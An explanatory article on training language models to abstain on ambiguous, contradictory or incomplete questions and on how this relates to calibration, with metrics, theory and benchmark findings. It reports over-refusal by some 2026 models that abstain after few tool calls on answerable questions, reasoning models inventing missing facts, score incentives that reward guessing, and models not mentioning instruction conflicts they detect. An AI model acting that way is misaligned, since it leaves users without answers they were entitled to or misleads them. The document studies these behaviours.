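# Training language models to abstain with ambiguous and contradictory queries, and its effect on calibration

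## What abstention, ambiguity and calibration mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It will often answer a question confidently even when the question has no answer. Developers can counter this by adding questions with no single right answer to the training data and rewarding the model for pointing out the problem. This practice, here called "query injection", has no settled name. It is meant to reduce made-up answers. Some developers also hope it will improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual accuracy. Whether reducing made-up answers also improves calibration depends on the kind of question.

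### Three questions

A question gives a garden's width as 8 metres and its length as both 12 and 14 metres, then asks for its area. The conflicting lengths come from an example in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025). The area is 96 or 112 square metres, depending on which length the reader uses, but neither answer fits everything in the question. A good response points out the conflict and asks which length is right. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test set of flawed inputs, defines this kind of contradiction as a text with at least two necessary premises that cannot both hold under any reasonable interpretation. Conflicting remarks about the colour of the garden's fence would not meet this definition, because the colour is not needed to calculate the area.

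*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "Where does the new fallout game take place?" as an example of a query that is ambiguous because it has several readings. Fallout is a series of video games, and the answer is Appalachia if the user means *Fallout 76* but somewhere else if they mean another game. A good response asks which game they mean or gives the setting of each likely one.

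"What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" is a difficult question, but nothing is wrong with it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists it as a question about someone too obscure for many models. A model that knows Schlingensief was a German film and theatre director should say so, and a model that doesn't should say "I don't know". Asking the user to clarify the question would not help.

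The doubt in the Schlingensief case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know or cannot work out. More training data or a search engine would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, so more knowledge would not remove it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give abstention as the remedy for aleatoric uncertainty and retrieval or further training as the remedy for epistemic uncertainty. The two kinds do not always occur together. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may know its subject and still produce several valid responses because the question was ambiguous.

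These labels come from statistics and fit language imperfectly. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, observe that a user can clear up an ambiguity with one remark, so the uncertainty is hardly irreducible. Cole and colleagues speak instead of denotational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the question asks. They write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as a sum over possible meanings $d$:

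$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Suppose a model gives two readings of a question equal weight and is 90% sure of a different answer under each. Each answer then gets a probability of about 45%, although the model knows the subject well. Real models often don't spread their probability this way. Goloburda and colleagues gave five models 539 ambiguous questions, and the models mostly settled on one reading and answered it. Those answers had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions. These terms are even harder to apply to contradictions, since a model can be certain that the garden, as described, has no single area.

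### Kinds of unanswerable question

An unanswerable question has no determinate answer as written. Most examples in this field have one of four faults. The dog and leopard examples in the table come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models decline to answer.

| Fault | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: several reasonable readings lead to different answers | Where does the new Fallout game take place? | Ask which game, or answer for each |
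| Incomplete: the question lacks a necessary fact | My dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much should I give her? | Ask for the dog's weight, or give the dose as 5 mg times the weight in kg |
| Contradictory: the conditions cannot all hold | What is the area of a garden 8 m wide, 12 m long and also 14 m long? | Name the clash and ask which length is right |
| False premise: the question assumes something untrue | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |

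Researchers differ in how they categorize questions that call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues use six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. They don't treat contradiction as a separate scenario, but *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does. In *RefusalBench*, the fault is often in a passage supplied with the question, such as a company report that gives revenue as both 10 and 12 million dollars.

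Ambiguity is the hardest fault to identify because it comes in degrees. When Cole and colleagues tried to predict which questions human raters had marked as ambiguous, their best method was right 58% of the time, on a set where 53% of the questions were marked ambiguous. One explanation they offer is that all queries are somewhat ambiguous. A contradiction in arithmetic is much less open to dispute, so a program can check for it more easily.

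### What counts as abstaining

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. Wen and colleagues describe it as a spectrum, with "I don't know" at one end and partial abstentions such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose..." further along. They list five ways a model can express abstention: saying that it cannot help, refuting the question, presenting several perspectives without choosing one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, or citing a lack of knowledge or certainty.

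In their framework, a system may abstain because the query is unanswerable, the model is too unsure of its response, or the exchange conflicts with human values. The framework uses three scores between 0 and 1: $a(x)$ for the answerability of the query $x$, $c(x,y)$ for the model's confidence in its response $y$, and $h$ for agreement with human values. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores. Refusals of harmful requests fall under $h$ and are a separate subject.

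Of the other two scores, answerability $a(x)$ depends only on the question, so neither a strong model nor a weak one can solve the garden problem. Confidence $c(x,y)$ also depends on the model, so the right response to the Schlingensief question varies between models. Expecting query injection to improve calibration therefore means expecting training aimed at $a(x)$ to carry over to $c(x,y)$.

Studies also disagree about which responses count as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues accept any reply that expresses enough uncertainty or identifies the problem, including one that corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question. Wen and colleagues exclude replies that reframe the question. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term even more narrowly and ranks five responses to a problem with a missing premise. From best to worst, the model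 can ask for the premise, answer with a formula that contains the unknown quantity, abstain, state an assumption and answer, or silently invent the missing value. For the dog's medicine, "5 mg times her weight in kilograms" therefore scores above a plain refusal. Two studies can report different abstention rates for identical replies, and a high rate is a poor measure of how useful the replies were.

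Noticing a fault and naming it are also separate skills. Muhamed and colleagues score them separately and find that many models can do one without the other. A model that answers "I don't know" to the garden question avoids an error but doesn't tell the user which measurement to check.

### Two ways to train the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example questions paired with the responses that the developer wants. As in the original training, the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token in the example more probable. One difference, according to Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that developers mask out the question, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users type. To teach abstention,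 a developer pairs the garden question with a reply that points out the clash, and does the same for many other flawed questions. That reply suits any model, but for the Schlingensief question the developer must first find out whether this particular model can answer it. If it can, training it to reply "I don't know" would teach it to withhold the answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name for this method, which uses a checking program in place of the usual learned judge of quality. In the cycle *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model produces several candidate solutions to a question, the program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the training update makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect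 ones less likely. For an unanswerable question, the developer can have the program give the 1 to a response that abstains. Lambert explains that a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, since all the candidates then score the same, and many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. By the same logic, a model that never abstains on the garden question scores 0 every time and doesn't learn to abstain. Something else, perhaps a round of supervised fine-tuning, must first get it to abstain some of the time.

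### Reading a model's confidence

To compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, researchers need to express confidence as a number. One way is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives a probability for the whole answer. Long answers get lower probabilities because they have more factors, so researchers often take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. Cole and colleagues point out that this method also measures only the probability of one wording, while the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "Appalachia" and "It is set in Appalachia" are the same answer, but its probability is split between them.

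The other common source is the number a model gives, such as "80%", when a researcher asks how sure it is. This works on almost any task, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that for models with instruction training it is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities. But the number also changes with the phrasing of the request, and it doesn't separate whether the model has registered its uncertainty from whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. These often differ when the question is flawed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification unprompted. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated numbers are not, or the reverse, so a claim about calibration is hard to interpret unless it specifies which was used.

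### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

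For example, a model might give 100 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 40, and 24 of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 69%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

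$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The high-confidence group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The other group has no gap. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 would be perfect. With real data the confidences vary continuously, so ECE depends partly on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups.

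AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 of them, and the two are tied in 1,059, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. The model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers to trust, even though the model is nearly calibrated. Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well while being poorly calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes this in preferring AUROC for signals whose numerical scale is unreliable. For example, a model that reported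 0.3 for every right answer and 0.2 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.222, where lower is better. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions that the score splits into calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ in accuracy) and the uncertainty of the task. For these answers, the split is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139, so overconfidence raises the score by more than resolution lowers it. If the model had reported a confidence of 0.69 every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved to 0.214, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. An improvement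 in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognising its own mistakes.

Abstention complicates all these measures because it changes which answers they include. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Suppose the model now declines whenever its confidence is below 0.8, which is the simplest form of selective prediction. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on the answered questions rises from 69% to 75%. ECE worsens from 0.09 to 0.15 because the well-calibrated group is no longer counted, even though no confidence value has changed. Comparing ECE before and after abstention training requires using the same questions both times, or at least reporting coverage. For unanswerable questions, it also requires a rule for what counts as correct. Goloburda and colleagues mark a request for clarification as right and any definite answer as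 wrong.

A model that abstains too readily over-refuses, meaning it declines answerable questions that it could have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues give a simpler measure, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. If all 100 questions were answerable, that share would be 40% with the threshold at 0.8. But only 24 of those 40 abstentions would be over-refusals, because the model's other 16 answers were wrong. Counting over-refusals therefore requires knowing what the model would have said, which in a training experiment usually means running the version from before that training on the same questions.

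## Theory: refusing flawed questions and knowing one's accuracy

The threshold of 0.8 in the last example was arbitrary. The theory of selective prediction shows how to choose a threshold and the information a model needs about itself for that threshold to work. It also shows why a model can learn to refuse flawed questions without learning to estimate how often its answers are right.

### A predictor and a rule for answering

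*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$. The predictor $f$ gives an answer for every input, and the selection function $g$ either releases that answer or replaces it with "don't know". Usually $g$ compares a confidence score with a threshold.

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of abstaining to a 1957 paper on character recognition, in which C. K. Chow set one cost for a wrong answer and another for rejecting the input. The system then answers or rejects, whichever has the lower expected cost. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $\gamma$, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is at most $\gamma$.

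El-Yaniv and Wiener later described such systems by their coverage $\phi$ and their selective risk $R$, which is the error rate among the answers they release. Chow's expected cost per question is then $R\phi + \gamma(1-\phi)$. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper. The 100 answers in the earlier example give two points on such a curve, with a risk of 31% at full coverage and 25% at 60% coverage. A developer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk.

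Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this method to deep neural networks. Their algorithm searches a labelled sample for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, with only a small chance of failure. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

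The confidence scores in this method only have to rank right answers above wrong ones, because the labelled sample determines the threshold. They don't have to be probabilities, so a badly calibrated model can have an excellent risk-coverage curve. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw in the area under that curve, a popular summary of performance, because users can't easily interpret a score that overstates the chance of being right.

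### When answering pays

A model that has to decide for itself needs an actual probability. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with $\gamma = 1/(1+c)$.

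A poorly calibrated model applies this rule to the wrong confidence value. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model is 0.9 confident in every answer but right only 70% of the time. It answers every question because its confidence is above 0.75. At 0.9 accuracy it would gain an average of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per question, but its actual average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. It would score higher by declining every question, as a model with the same knowledge and a calibrated confidence of 0.7 would do.

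Such losses occur in practice. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

A negative score does not by itself show that the model's confidence is wrong. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a model can follow a stated threshold only if abstention is an available reply, the model compares the threshold with a probability of being right, and it has a usable estimate of that probability. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention across 12 openly released model versions rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising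 the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the wording had made the models abstain and the threshold hardly mattered. Abstention training could have a similar effect, so a higher abstention rate after training is not evidence of better calibration.

Some models seem to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's rescaled token probabilities were the best predictor of whether it would abstain. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. That is roughly how a model should behave if it lost a little over 3 points for a wrong answer.

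### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

When $c$ is 0, the threshold is also 0, and any chance of being right makes a guess better than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the field normally grades models this way. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing made-up facts.

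Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so a change that makes a model guess more can look like progress. In an example from the 2026 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the same set of factual questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

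The same incentive applies when the score is a training reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a model that maximises its reward will attempt an answer as long as it has any chance of being correct. An error penalty changes this, but a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), models trained this way cannot adapt when different users want different levels of caution. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold in the question. (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

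The mathematics shows which strategy scores best, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues identify another source of guessing in the original training on text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from this training will make up at least 20% of birthdays.

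### Judging whether a question has an answer

In selective classification, every input has a correct label and the only uncertainty is whether $f$ predicts it, but the question about the garden with two lengths has no correct answer. A developer could add "no answer exists" to the possible labels, but pointing out the contradiction would then be a prediction like any other, which a model could make correctly with 99% confidence. Learning to spot contradictions improves the predictor but may leave its calibration unchanged.

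Wen and colleagues likewise observe that answerability is difficult to model in terms of confidence. Ambiguity is also hard to fit into the theory. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Neither the question nor the answer reveals the mistake, so they exclude such cases from their framework.

A model can learn to refuse flawed questions without learning how accurate it is, and the reverse is also possible. In a numerical example, a model is asked 1,000 questions, of which 100 are contradictory. It answers all 1,000 with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of the other 900 right, which is 630 correct answers and an overall accuracy of 63%. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.27. The table compares this model with one that has learned only to refuse exactly the 100 contradictory questions and another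 that has learned only to report a confidence of 0.7 on the answerable ones.

| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Average confidence | Gap | Gap on the 900 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Refuses the 100 contradictory questions | 900 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reports 0.7 on answerable questions | 1,000 | 63% | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0 |

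Refusing the contradictory questions reduces the gap from 0.27 to 0.20, but the model still gives the same 900 answers to the answerable questions, with the same excessive confidence. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the refusals raise the average score over all 1,000 questions from −0.48 to −0.18. The remaining loss is an average of 0.2 points per answerable question, as in the earlier calculation.

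The model in the last row has a much smaller gap but still produces a made-up answer to every contradictory question. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

### When the training could carry over

For query injection to improve calibration generally, the uncertainty that flawed questions produce in the model must resemble the uncertainty that hard answerable questions produce. A simple reward scheme shows why. Suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer to a sound question, 1 for abstaining on a flawed one and 0 otherwise. Let $u$ be the model's estimate that the question is flawed, and $q$ its chance of answering correctly if the question is sound. Answering earns $(1-u)q$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so abstaining pays when

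$$\frac{u}{1-u} > q$$

If contradictions are easy to spot, $u$ is close to 1 for flawed questions and close to 0 for sound ones. On a sound question with $u = 0$, abstaining gets no reward, so the model should guess even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. In this case, training on flawed questions teaches the model to recognise flaws but doesn't remove its incentive to guess on sound questions.

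The outcome differs if the model cannot tell a contradictory problem from one it has merely failed to solve. If 10% of the problems it confuses in this way are flawed, $u$ is 0.1 for all of them, and abstaining earns more reward on average than answering whenever $q$ is below about 0.11. The reward then favours declining the hardest answerable questions. If half of them are flawed, abstaining earns more for any $q$ below 1, so the same confusion can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines even questions it would probably get right.

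Whether real questions meet the condition probably depends on the type of fault. The contradiction in the garden question is visible in the text, but nothing in the question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation shows whether the model knows the answer. That depends on the model's memory, so learning to look for clashing numbers doesn't help. Ambiguous questions seem closer to meeting the condition, since two readings produce two competing answers, much as a half-remembered fact might, but the models that Goloburda and colleagues tested mostly settled on one reading. A mathematics problem with a missing premise may be a better match for a hard problem, because the model can work on either for a long time without reaching a result.

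Extra caution also has to target the questions the model would answer wrongly. In the example, the model could close its remaining gap by refusals alone if it withheld 200 of its 270 wrong answers and none of its right ones, leaving 630 right out of 700. If it instead declined 200 answerable questions at random, its expected accuracy would stay at 70% and it would lose about 140 right answers. To do better than random, it needs some indication of which answers are wrong. Learning to spot flawed questions provides that only if uncertainty about a question has something in common with uncertainty about the answer.

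Researchers disagree about how widely learned refusal generalises. Wen and colleagues report that the researchers who developed R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method that teaches refusal, consider refusal a skill independent of the task. Feng and colleagues, however, found that such training struggled to generalise across subject areas and models. Even if refusal did generalise widely, that would not show whether the model's confidence in its remaining answers had become better calibrated.

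### Outlier exposure

Researchers had tried a similar approach on image and text classifiers before today's chatbots existed. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes will assign one of them to any image, often confidently, even if the image belongs to none. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added such misfits to the training data and taught the classifier to be unsure about them. Their training minimises

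$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\bigl[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual one and falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct class $y$ of an ordinary example $x$. The second applies to an outlier $x'$ and is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which is the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count, and the researchers chose it so that accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed.

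They then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier absent from training. For CIFAR-10, with the detector set to catch 95% of outliers, exposure reduced the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a film-review classifier that had seen Wikipedia sentences as outliers in training, the AUROC for telling reviews from other text rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. A house-number classifier that had seen photographs of natural scenes as outliers also became better at detecting emojis.

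This supports part of the case for query injection, because training on some unsuitable inputs helped with quite different ones. However, the benefit depended on the outliers used. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Moving from 10 to 30 classes of outlier clearly improved detection, but going beyond 30 added little. In the text experiments, outliers that differed too obviously from the ordinary data gave the network easy cues and produced weaker detectors. Similarly, if a developer makes every contradictory problem by adding a clashing sentence at the end, the model may learn to react to the extra sentence rather than to the contradiction.

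The analogy is weaker for hard answerable questions. The 2018 experiments tested how well classifiers detect new outliers, which correspond to new kinds of flawed question. A hard answerable question is more like a blurred photograph of a cat, which has a correct class that the classifier may miss. Outlier exposure also trains the probabilities directly, whereas query injection usually trains a model to write a refusal and sets no target for its confidence in other answers. A classifier with an extra "reject" class would be a closer equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this too and found that, even with exposure, it detected outliers less well than the ordinary class probabilities did.

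They also reported better calibration, but on test data that included outliers. Lower confidence on the outliers alone can produce such a gain. In the 1,000-question example, suppose the model still answered everything but reported zero confidence on the 100 contradictory questions. Its expected calibration error would fall from 0.27 to 0.18, even though it would still be 90% confident and 70% accurate on the other 900.

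## Observation: how existing models handle flawed questions

Many models do not already decline flawed questions, so there is still a reason to train them with query injection. A few models from late 2026, however, decline so readily that they also reject answerable questions. Models also seem to detect some kinds of flaw without mentioning them. For those flaws, training would mainly have to teach a model to use what it has detected when it writes its answer.

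### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled AbstentionBench because earlier tests usually covered a single type of question. They shortlisted 82 datasets, kept 16 general ones in which some questions call for abstention, and added four on mathematics and science. The collection has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They made three of the mathematics and science sets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems, so a long word problem might become just "How much change does she get?"

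The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Since a model could get perfect recall by always abstaining, the study also checked how many abstentions were appropriate, and generally most were.

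Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the one with 8 billion.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built on: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where this training raises accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. They expressed plenty of doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer.

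The two models in each pair share their original training, so the reasoning training probably caused the drop, but two pairs are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, while its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. The same experiment with o1 gave mixed results.

The developers of Tulu 3 released a copy of the models after each stage of training, which gives a clue to the cause. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences raised abstention in most scenarios, but abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few of them. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered abstention again. Other researchers have measured this loss with a set of unanswerable mathematics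 problems called SUM. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest adding more questions with missing context to the fine-tuning data, which would be a form of query injection.

The automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabeled abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 12% of the time, and a real fall from 60% to 40% would look like a fall from 58% to 42%. Such errors make differences between models look smaller. If the judge erred more often on reasoning models, however, it could create a false difference. The human check cannot rule this out, because it covered only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. AbstentionBench also does not measure calibration, because it records whether a model abstained but not how confident it was.

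### Models from 2026

Newer models were evaluated on different tests, so the change since AbstentionBench can't be measured exactly. The clearest difference is that most of them now abstain when the test offers abstention as an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, accepts "insufficient evidence" as a reply to every question. It was the right reply to 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 gave it in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. Moon's experiment with the "I abstain" line showed that offering such a reply is a strong hint, so these figures are weak evidence of how the same models behave without one.

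Some of the newest models also gave this reply to answerable questions. The table shows 123 runs per model on 41 answerable questions that needed a map, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 61 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 85 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 88 | 25 |

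GPT-6 Astra made only one error, but it gave far fewer right answers than GPT-6 Sol. Which model did better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, Astra scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 points.

Much of this caution doesn't look like a careful estimate of confidence. In the larger group of questions that includes these 41, the three most cautious models in the table usually abstained after two or three tool calls, without opening an image, but typically made five to ten calls when they answered. Astra declined 25 of the questions in that group on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time. This shows that the evidence needed to answer those 12 was available, though it doesn't prove that Astra could have answered them.

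A test needs matched questions to tell good abstention from general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each of its 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science in two versions, one with the correct option and one with another wrong option instead. A model that abstains on everything does well on the second version but poorly on the first.

Anthropic's tests of its own models show no steady rise in abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September,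 reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresents files and earlier messages less often than previous models. On factual questions without web access, however, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Those questions test gaps in the model's knowledge, so they don't show how it would handle the question about the garden with two lengths.

Models still did poorly on the flawed mathematics problems in *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The 99 ill-posed problems came from mathematicians' submissions that reviewers had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or lack of a unique answer. Most of the flaws were genuine mistakes, so they lack the signs that a researcher leaves by deleting or adding a sentence. Models scored only for diagnosing the flaw, which GLM-5 did in 49.5% of attempts, GPT-5 in 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.6% and Qwen3-235B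 in 2.7%.

All four are older than the models in the table, and newer models are much better at mathematics. Mathematical ability may not be enough to catch flawed problems, because larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the valid problems without a similar gain on the ill-posed ones. The failures were also inconsistent. GLM-5 diagnosed 74% of the flaws at least once in three attempts, so reinforcement learning would have some successes to reward.

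It is also getting harder to tell how models behave without abstention training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data in which "IDK" is the target for factual questions that depend on an unstated source or date, such as a product's calorie count. Good results from recent models may therefore reflect some query injection, and few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

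### Conflicts that models notice but don't mention

Researchers can use conflicting instructions to directly compare whether a model notices a flaw with whether it tells the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 instructions for tasks such as writing an email or a story. GPT-4o added requirements on content, length, format and style, then wrote further requirements that contradicted them. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators revised debatable conflicts, such as a request for 150 to 200 words alongside a request to be brief.

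The better models were usually right when asked whether an instruction contained a conflict. He et al. scored them by F1, which combines the share of real conflicts a model detects with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%.

The same models behaved differently when they received only the task. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any problem 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%.

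The detection scores may be somewhat inflated because He et al. appended every conflicting requirement to the end of the instruction, a pattern that a model could pick up on. Detection was worse when the two requirements were of different kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one kind, such as two lengths, and 74.6% on conflicts between kinds, such as a required phrase and a required tone.

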